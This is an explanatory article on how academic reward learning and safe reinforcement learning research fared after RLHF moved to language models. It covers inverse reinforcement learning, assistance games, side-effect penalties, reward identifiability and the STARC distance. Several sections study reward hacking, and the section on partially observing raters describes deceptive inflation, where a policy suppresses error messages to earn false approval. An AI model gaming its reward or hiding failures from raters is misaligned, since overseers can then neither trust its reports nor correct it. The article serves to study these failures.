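# What became of academic reward learning and safe reinforcement learning research after 2022

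## What the research programmes were before language models took over

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. Its best-known successes were in games, where the rules define the score. From the late 1990s, a smaller line of research, much of it at universities, worked on two problems that arise in other tasks. Reward learning tries to infer the score from what people do or prefer when nobody can write a good one. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit the damage an agent does while earning its score. Both remained specialist subjects until 2022, when OpenAI described how it had used one kind of reward learning to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3.

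*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, supplied much of the field's vocabulary. It illustrated accidents with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because the direct path is quicker (a side effect), cover a mess with something opaque so that it no longer detects any mess (reward hacking), or put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways of mopping (a failure of safe exploration).

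### The Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Suppose the cleaning robot stands on a small grid with a spill in one cell and a vase in another. The MDP for this scene has a set of states $S$ (where the robot stands, and whether the vase is whole), a set of actions $A$ (up, down, left, right), transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a policy as the discounted reward that it collects on average from a starting state:

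$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of DeepMind test environments no larger than ten cells by ten, used a scoring rule that suits the example. Entering the goal cell earns 50 points and ends the episode, and each step loses 1 point. With the spill as the goal, the short route takes four steps and goes through the vase, while the long route takes six and leaves it intact. Without discounting, the short route earns 50 − 4 = 46 points and the long one 44. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap widens to about 33.0 against 24.8. The best policy breaks the vase in both cases because no term in the reward depends on the vase.

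Leike and colleagues therefore gave each environment a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer actually wants. If the hidden score takes off 10 points for a broken vase, the short route drops to 36 and the long one scores higher. They call it a specification problem when the visible and hidden scores differ. They ran two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the suite. Both learned to collect the visible reward fairly well but did badly on the hidden score in the specification problems. Leike and colleagues said this was unsurprising, since neither algorithm has any way to find out what the reward leaves out.

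### Four research questions

One way to deal with a missing reward is to infer it from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an MDP without its reward and a record of someone acting in it, and looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is optimal, or nearly so. Stuart Russell of Berkeley proposed IRL in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Say a person on the same grid always takes the six-step route. If breaking the vase loses $c$ points, the short route is worth $46-c$, so the person's choice makes sense for any $c$ above 2. Penalties of 3 and 300 both fit the recorded behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits it too, because every route is then equally good. Ng and Russell noticed this ambiguity at the start, and Arora and Doshi, at the University of Georgia, still put it first among the difficulties in 2018.

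IRL still had successes. In the best known, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of remote-controlled helicopter flight, then used the result as the reward for training the helicopter to do advanced manoeuvres. Others used IRL to predict taxi drivers' routes or to teach robots to steer around pedestrians. The practical obstacle was scale. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of machine learning for self-driving cars, repeats Arora and Doshi's estimate that existing methods worked poorly with more than a few dozen states or ten actions, and driving has far more than that.

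A second Berkeley programme began as a criticism of the first. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in IRL. The first, which is easy to repair, is that a robot watching a person who likes coffee could learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to make coffee for the person. The second is more serious. IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach. On the grid, a person who knows that the robot is learning might walk up to the vase, stop, and turn back. This detour wastes steps but shows the robot much more than taking the long route directly would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the situation as an assistance game, in which the person and the robot share one reward but only the person knows what it is.

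Their examples were tiny: a robot navigating a grid, and a choice between making paperclips and staples. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), also from Berkeley, cut the computation by an exponential factor and could solve larger games, though still small ones. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as mainly a tool for analysis. He doubted that the Bayesian inference of the time could track uncertainty about goals in systems advanced enough to pose a threat.

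Research on side effects took the opposite approach, leaving the reward incomplete and discouraging unnecessary change in general. Amodei and colleagues argued that a designer can add a penalty for breaking a vase but cannot list everything in an office that a robot might break. They added that because knocking over furniture is bad in nearly every task, one remedy might work even across tasks with unrelated goals. The hard part is defining what counts as change and what baseline to measure it against. Victoria Krakovna and others at DeepMind worked on this, as did Alexander Turner at Oregon State University. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for actions that alter how well it could pursue other goals. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he found that it produced cautious but still useful behaviour on gridworlds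 even when he picked the other goals at random.

Gridworld experiments didn't show whether any of this would work in more complex environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced procedurally generated, game-like levels that keep changing as the agent moves. The first agents trained there scored well but wrecked their surroundings. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied the penalty approach from gridworlds to SafeLife.

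Safe exploration concerns the learning period itself. A robot that has never met a vase can find out by trial and error that vases break only by breaking one, and with a wet mop and an electrical outlet a single trial may be too many. Much of the mathematics uses the constrained MDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a cost $C(s,a)$, separate from the reward, and a limit $d$. Let $V^{\pi}_C(s_0)$ be the discounted cost that a policy collects on average, calculated like $V^{\pi}(s_0)$ but with $C$ in place of $R$. The agent then has to solve

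$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi}(s_0)\quad\text{with}\quad V^{\pi}_C(s_0)\le d$$

Let a broken vase cost 1 and let $d$ be 0.1, again without discounting. The best policy takes the short route one time in ten, for an average return of 0.1 × 46 + 0.9 × 44 = 44.2. The limit applies to the average cost, so the optimal policy uses the whole allowance and still breaks a vase in one episode out of ten on average. The constraint also applies only to the finished policy. Leike and colleagues used "safe exploration" to mean the separate problem of whether the agent respects the constraint while it is learning.

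Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley published constrained policy optimisation in 2017, an algorithm meant to come close to satisfying its constraints at every update. In the same year, Felix Berkenkamp, Matteo Turchetta and Andreas Krause of ETH Zürich and Angela Schoellig of Toronto used control theory to derive stability guarantees for learning systems. Test environments ranged from small gridworlds to simulated robots. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) used a four-by-four grid with fire cells and DeepMind's island gridworld, where entering the water counts as a catastrophe. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the gridworlds alongside OpenAI's Safety Gym, in which simulated robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) steer towards a goal past unsafe areas.

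### Learning a reward from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs someone who can demonstrate the task at least passably. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot, but people can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. Several groups, including Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin, had already used human ratings or rankings to train agents, mostly on simple tasks. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to neural networks and much harder tasks (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*).

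Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improved its policy against the current estimate of the reward, $\hat r$. The system picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person said which was better. A neural network then adjusted $\hat r$ to fit the answers collected so far, on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip 1 grows with its total estimated reward:

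$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observes and does at step $t$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If a careful cleaning robot's clip totals 2 points more than a careless one's, the model predicts that people choose the careful one about 88% of the time. Training lowers the cross-entropy between predictions and answers, which penalises confident wrong predictions most. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is clear.

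On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, the system used 5,500 human comparisons with mixed results, and it never got past the first level of Qbert with human feedback. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. These results call for some caution because the researchers gave the feedback themselves for the backflip and two of the robotics tasks, and each robotics result with human feedback comes from a single run. The most telling failure came when the reward network trained only on comparisons from the start of a run. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played endless rallies, because the learned reward had captured only part of the game.

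Demonstrations and comparisons both provide evidence about a person's hidden reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the goal of preference learning as learning this reward, "as in IRL", but from preferences instead of a human policy. Christiano and colleagues also observed that one could read their set-up as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, kept the Bradley–Terry assumption but warned that ignoring the ways in which people are irrational may lead to poor inferences about what they prefer.

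### The pipeline that moved to language models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method with three steps.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used some 13,000 prompts.
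2. Reward model. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. The team split every ranking into pairs and trained a second network to give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_l$. For one pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ turns a difference of scores into a probability.
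3. Policy optimisation. Starting from the model of step 1, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO raised the reward model's score on 31,000 further prompts, less a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}\right]$$

In the penalty, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model after step 1 and $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training. If training makes an answer four times as likely, the objective falls by $\beta\log 4$, about $1.4\beta$. Averaged over answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers that people ranked, and a policy that drifts far from those answers may find text that scores well but reads badly. The Pong agent with its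 endless rallies had the same problem.

The results explain why the method spread. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their judgements were noisy, though, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of people whose judgements they had not been trained on. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits models to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

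Step 2 is reward learning in the strict sense. With two options, the Bradley–Terry formula reduces to $\sigma$ of the difference in scores, so the loss for InstructGPT is the 2017 loss applied to answers instead of clips. As before, adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the team had to fix the zero point by hand. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. Only the reward is missing, and it has to come from data. The paper's table of problem types puts RLHF under preference-based reinforcement learning and lists IRL separately.

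The other questions did not carry over to language models as directly. Ouyang and colleagues trained in what they call a bandit environment, in which the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. Nothing in that environment can break, so there are no side effects to measure. A bad answer during training does little harm, so the problem of safe exploration hardly arises. The person is a labeller who ranks answers, usually to someone else's prompt, whereas in the assistance game the person was a partner who might teach the agent.

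Some researchers had expected reward learning to absorb part of this work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued that a good enough learned reward would already penalise side effects, resistance to being switched off and similar faults, and called reward modelling a "one-stop solution" for such problems. If so, a separate theory of side effects is unnecessary. But the argument assumes, as they acknowledge, that a model can learn what users intend with sufficient accuracy. Their list of faults also omits unsafe exploration, and a correct reward does not prevent accidents while it is being learned. After 2022 reward learning had an industry behind it, and the other branches of the field had to show that they still solved a problem it did not.

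### Three tests

Three tests help in judging what became of each programme. The first is whether anyone still studies the original problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, tests language-model agents on the problems from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). It presents the original environments as text, in prompts that give the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions but neither the objective nor the reward.

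The second test is whether someone has fully restated the problem for language models. A full restatement has a counterpart for each part of the old problem: the states, the person whose reward is being learned, and the cost and its limit. A paper can mention IRL or safe reinforcement learning in its title without meeting this test.

Third, many of the older results were theorems, whose guarantees hold only under their own assumptions. For attainable utility preservation, Turner proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, converges. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts his penalty to the supervision of AI systems, replaces the values he used with arbitrary scoring functions, and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the system runs. This gives a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes that holds for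 a finite number of observations. The guarantee differs from Turner's and is perhaps more useful in practice, but the new scores need not measure an agent's ability to pursue other goals, which was the central idea of the original penalty.

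## What human data can and cannot reveal about the reward

Ng and Russell knew in 2000 that demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous, as with the vase penalties of 3 and 300, but for most kinds of human data nobody had worked out how much ambiguity remained. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford did much of that work from 2022 on, with Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI, Stuart Russell and others. They studied partial identifiability, where several rewards fit the data equally well however much data there is, and misspecification, where people do not produce the data in the way the algorithm assumes.

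### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats each kind of human data as a function $f$ that maps a reward to something observable, such as a policy or a set of preferences. Even with unlimited data, a learner cannot distinguish the true reward $R^*$ from any other reward $R'$ for which $f(R')=f(R^*)$. Whether this ambiguity does any harm depends on what the learned reward is for. If $g$ maps a reward to what the designer wants from it, such as the best policy, the ambiguity is harmless when $f(R')=f(R^*)$ always implies $g(R')=g(R^*)$.

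The best-known ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If one cell of the long route has a potential of 10, every other cell has 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the robot earns an extra 9 on entering that cell and loses 10 on leaving it a step later. Discounted by one step, the loss is also worth 9, so the route is worth the same as before. Over a whole episode, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, and the agent can't influence that.

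A less familiar ambiguity arises when an action has uncertain results. If a step lands the robot in either of two cells with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 2 for the two cells have the same average as rewards of 5 and −1. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves this average $S'$-redistribution. Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, is also harmless for many purposes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

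Different kinds of data leave different amounts of this freedom.

| Human data, in unlimited supply | What stays undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who takes every optimal action and no other | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Demonstrations by someone who errs less often when errors cost more | Potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution | Yes |
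| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with one shared potential for all starting states, and rewards for moves that never occur | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments of any length | At least the scale, and in some environments much more | Not always |

The second row assumes Boltzmann rationality, a model in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

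$$\pi(a|s)\propto e^{\lambda A^*(s,a)}$$

Here $A^*(s,a)$ is the value of the action minus the value of the best one, and $\lambda$, the temperature parameter, determines how reliably the person acts on the difference. Suppose there is no discounting and $\lambda=1$. At the fork between the two routes, a vase penalty of 3 makes the long route 1 point better, and the person takes it 73% of the time. With a penalty of 300, they practically never take the short route. We can therefore infer the size of the penalty from how often the person takes the worse route, which we could not do if they always took the better one.

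Comparisons behave the same way, which is why the error-free ones in the last row are less informative than the noisy ones. Suppose someone always prefers a clean floor to a dirty one and a dirty floor to a broken vase. This order does not tell the robot whether to risk a shortcut that leads to a clean floor nine times in ten and a broken vase otherwise. However, Skalse and colleagues' result for noisy comparisons depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise and on raters judging each pair many times. It also requires the fragments to include single moves and even empty clips, which raters in practice never see.

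An ambiguity in the reward that doesn't matter in the environment where the data came from can cause serious errors in another. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the example of a grid with a slippery floor, where a robot that tries to step right ends up to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The following numbers illustrate the problem. One reward gives 1 for any of those three moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards have the opposite signs for moves to the left, so they are indistinguishable on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the robot goes where it intends, the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

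Skalse and colleagues generalised this into a theorem. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment than in the old one, a reward can fit all the old data and still have any average value for that action in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the state the agent reaches, and the result no longer holds if the reward depends only on the current state and the action. Designers who train an agent in a simulator and deploy it in the real world therefore have a reason to choose this simpler kind of reward, if it can express what they want.

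### One free constant per prompt

When a reward model for a language model is fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference. If answers $A$ and $B$ score 1 and 0, the model predicts that raters prefer $A$ 73% of the time, and it predicts the same for scores of 6 and 5. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant $c(x)$ to the scores for each prompt $x$ fits the data equally well. This is potential shaping in which each prompt is a starting state with its own potential. Comparing answers to different prompts would leave only one constant undetermined for the whole model, as in the third row of the table.

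For the usual training objective the constant does not matter. The policy that maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y'|x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)+c(x)$ doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the policy's formula by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$. If the starting model gives answers $A$ and $B$ a probability of 50% each and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy picks $A$ 73% of the time whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 6 and 5. The shift also doesn't change which of several answers to one prompt scores highest, because it changes all their scores by the same amount.

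The constant matters when people use a score as an absolute grade. A filter that keeps answers scoring above 3 rejects both answers in the first case and keeps both in the second, although the raters' judgements were identical. The constant also matters when people rank answers across prompts, for instance to pick the best material for a training set. If the answers to one prompt score 1 and 0 and the answers to another score 4 and 2, the worse answer to the second prompt outranks the better answer to the first. Adding 5 to both scores for the first prompt reverses the ranking without changing how well the model fits the comparisons.

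Ouyang and colleagues added a single constant to the scores of InstructGPT's reward model so that the labellers' own answers scored 0 on average. This fixes the average over prompts but not the offset of any particular prompt. In practice the offsets are not random, because a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, but developers cannot check them by comparing answers to the same prompt. If a score must separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, as in the cost models of Safe RLHF, raters have to indicate where zero is.

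Doubling every score leaves the order of policies unchanged, so it is harmless by the theorem above. But in the KL-regularised formula it has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and moves the 73% in the example to 88%. Erratic raters produce a flatter reward model, and the same $\beta$ then keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Developers tune $\beta$ by experiment anyway, so an error in scale is less serious than a wrong threshold.

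Research on the reward models people use has mostly measured how much they disagree. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to value-laden prompts, and found large differences between models trained for similar purposes. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how those answers rank, so when models rank them differently there must be another cause, perhaps different or insufficient training data. The theorems assume unlimited data and don't show how much of the disagreement more comparisons would remove.

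### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Judging whether a learned reward is nearly right requires a measure of distance between rewards. The size of the difference between two rewards doesn't work, because it doesn't reflect whether they lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward by 100 puts it far from the original by this measure, but the optimal behaviour stays the same. A tiny reward is close to its negative, even though optimising them leads to opposite behaviour.

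Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that removes the harmless differences before measuring. The computation has three steps.

1. Replace each reward with a standard representative $c(R)$, the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. One way is to take a fixed policy $\pi$, work out its value function $V^\pi$, and use the average of $R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')$ over the possible next states $S'$.
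2. Divide the result by its own size, which removes the scale.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are.

In the version that Skalse and Abate use for their theorems, the representative is the smallest reward in its class and the distance is

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|_2$$

For one prompt with three possible answers, step 1 amounts to subtracting the average score. Scores of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both become (1, 0, −1), so their distance is 0. Scores of (0, 1, 2) become (−1, 0, 1), which is at the maximum distance of 1 from the other two. A reward that gives every policy the same value is at distance 0.5 from every other reward. Skalse and Abate also say that unrelated (orthogonal) rewards are about 0.5 apart, but their formula gives about 0.71.

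The distance is useful because it limits how much can go wrong. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true return of policy $\pi$, and suppose the learned reward $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. For some constant $U$, the true return lost by switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

Under a matching lower bound, a large STARC distance always permits a proportionally large loss for some pair of policies. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Low error on a test set of comparisons gives no such guarantee, since optimising the learned reward moves the policy away from the answers in the test set.

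Skalse and colleagues tested how well distances between rewards predict regret, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. They used 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for STARC, 0.778 for EPIC (Gleave and colleagues, 2020) and 0.782 for DARD, a 2022 variant that accounts for the environment's dynamics. Changing how STARC measures size raised its correlation to 0.873.

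They also tried a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates ranked four alternative rewards correctly by their distance from the true one. But another reward differed from the true one only by potential shaping, so its real distance was 0, and the estimate was 0.90 out of a maximum of 2. With estimates this inflated, researchers can rank candidate rewards but can't establish that any of them is close enough to the true one. A language model's states are all possible texts, so any distance there would also have to be estimated from samples.

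### When the model of the person is wrong

Everything so far assumes that people behave as the algorithm expects. Let $f$ be the assumed relation between reward and behaviour, $g$ the real one, and $R^*$ the true reward. An IRL algorithm observes $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$ with tolerance $\epsilon$ if every such $R_h$ lies within distance $\epsilon$ of $R^*$. They also require that $f$ would meet the same tolerance if it were correct, that $f$ can account for every policy $g$ produces, and that $f$ and $g$ differ.

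Their 2022 paper used a stricter, all-or-nothing standard. It asked when the learned reward has exactly the same best policies as the true one, or ranks all policies in exactly the same order. The answer depends on the assumed model of behaviour:

- Assuming that people act optimally, IRL tolerates no deviation at all.
- Assuming Boltzmann rationality, IRL still finds the right best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It recovers the full ranking only if the sole mistake is a wrong temperature.
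- Maximum causal entropy, a third common model, assumes that people trade reward against keeping their choices random. For the full ranking, it tolerates only a wrong weight on the randomness.

The second result is encouraging for anyone who wants only a good policy, because a person can be erratic in many ways and still favour the right action on balance.

None of the three models, however, is robust to any error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that a nearly correct discount rate would still lead to a nearly correct reward, and left the question for later work. Their later analysis with the STARC distance showed that this fails in the worst case. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference.

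Their explanation uses three states. An agent at $s_0$ can go straight to $s_2$, or go through $s_1$. Suppose we modify a reward by adding $\gamma_1 x$ to the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and subtracting $x$ from the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$. For an agent with discount rate $\gamma_1$, this is potential shaping, so the value of the detour doesn't change. For an agent with rate $\gamma_2$, it changes by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)x$. Suppose the rates are 0.90 and 0.91, $x$ is 1,000, and the detour is originally worth 5 points more than the direct route to the agent with the second rate. The modification lowers the detour's value by 10, so that agent should now avoid it. An algorithm that assumes a rate of 0.90 cannot distinguish the modified reward from the original.

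The third kind of error is a small inaccuracy in the observed behaviour, which is unavoidable with a limited number of demonstrations. Skalse and Abate proved that a model of behaviour is robust to such errors if and only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. No continuous model meets this condition, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. A person who cares very slightly about the vase and one who very slightly wants it broken behave almost identically, yet their rewards are opposites. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because a reward can consist almost entirely of harmless shaping plus a very weak real preference.

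The practical importance of these theorems depends on how likely the bad cases are. All of them concern the worst case, where a single pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. The pair in the three-state example needs rewards of about 1,000 that nearly cancel to hide a preference worth 5. A learner that favours simple or sparse rewards might never propose such rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards could rescue some guarantees, provided the true reward stays in the set. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a long synthesis of their work, cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors but better models reduced them. Those experiments suggest that the damage is often more gradual than in the theorems' worst cases.

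Psychologists find that people discount hyperbolically, so their discount rate falls as the delay grows, while most IRL assumes a constant rate. Researchers have built hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk into IRL by hand, but learning a model of behaviour from data is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that if an algorithm infers both the reward and the model from the same behaviour, and prefers the simplest joint explanation, degenerate solutions are always available.

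These results matter little for imitation. The engineers who trained the helicopter needed a reward that produced good flying, whether or not it matched the pilot's real motives. The results matter a great deal when the aim is to learn what someone wants and act on it in new circumstances, as in an assistance game.

### Raters who see only part of the work

RLHF has a misspecification problem of its own, in that raters judge what they can see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Russell and Anca Dragan of Berkeley, analysed this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model the rater sees an observation $o$, such as a log or a summary, and forms a belief $B(\xi|o)$ about which full course of events $\xi$ lies behind it. The rater then compares the returns $G(\xi)$ to be expected under those beliefs:

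$$P(o_1\succ o_2)=\sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim B(\cdot|o_1)}[G(\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim B(\cdot|o_2)}[G(\xi)]\Big)$$

Suppose an agent has to install a piece of software. A successful installation is worth 5 points, a failure with visible error messages 0, and a failure with the messages suppressed −1, because it misleads the user. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded. The log's expected return is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8, so the rater prefers it to the visible failure about 98% of the time. A standard reward model therefore learns a value of 3.8 for the hidden failure. More comparisons bring the estimate closer to 3.8, not to the true value of −1.

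Lang and colleagues proved that a policy that maximises raters' evaluations without being truly optimal must have at least one of two faults when compared with a truly optimal policy. It may lead raters to overestimate its results more than they would overestimate those of the optimal policy, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may give up real value to correct an underestimate, for instance by spending effort on displaying its work, which they call overjustification. The theorem assumes only that the agent is optimised against what raters see, not that it intends to deceive them.

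If the designer knows the raters' beliefs, the learner can correct for them, though sometimes only in part. In the example, adding 1 to the value of success and subtracting 4 from the value of a hidden failure changes the average behind a clean log by 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the change cannot be detected from judgements of clean logs. The algebra is the same as in $S'$-redistribution, with the rater's beliefs in place of the transition probabilities. Other data can remove the ambiguity. If raters also see some installations that they can verify as successful, their judgements of those determine the value of success, and the value of a hidden failure can then be calculated from the judgements of clean logs. Lang and colleagues found that feedback determines returns up to a constant in some settings, but that in other realistic settings some ambiguity remains however much feedback is collected.

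The correction needs a model of what raters believe, which nobody has for real labelling work. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Patrick Forré looked for weaker conditions on such a model and suggested taking it from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. The proposal was preliminary, and they did not test it on a reward model in commercial use.

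### Is reinforcement learning outdated?

In February 2025, as he was finishing his doctorate, Skalse set out the programme behind most of these papers in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (Skalse, 2025). The programme covers which goals a reward can express, how to measure the difference between two rewards, what happens when an agent optimises the wrong one, and which learning methods reliably find a good one. He also answered a question he said people often asked him, whether reinforcement learning was outdated compared with language models.

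He conceded that developers train language models mainly by supervised learning, and that the reward step that follows is "not essential" because supervised fine-tuning or prompting can achieve similar results. But he argued that reward optimisation is the only way to give a system a goal that is not limited by what people already know how to do. Imitating strong human players can produce a strong chess program, perhaps even a slightly superhuman one, but the program must search for whatever wins to invent new strategies and far outclass people. He expected reward optimisation to become important again once language models moved beyond automating familiar work. He added that his theory concerns sequential decision problems, not any particular algorithm, so it would apply however a system came to pursue a goal.

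The prediction came true sooner than the concession implied. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. In an experimental version that skipped supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning alone raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. This kind of training then spread through the industry, and by 2026 it was hard to call the reward step optional for a reasoning model.

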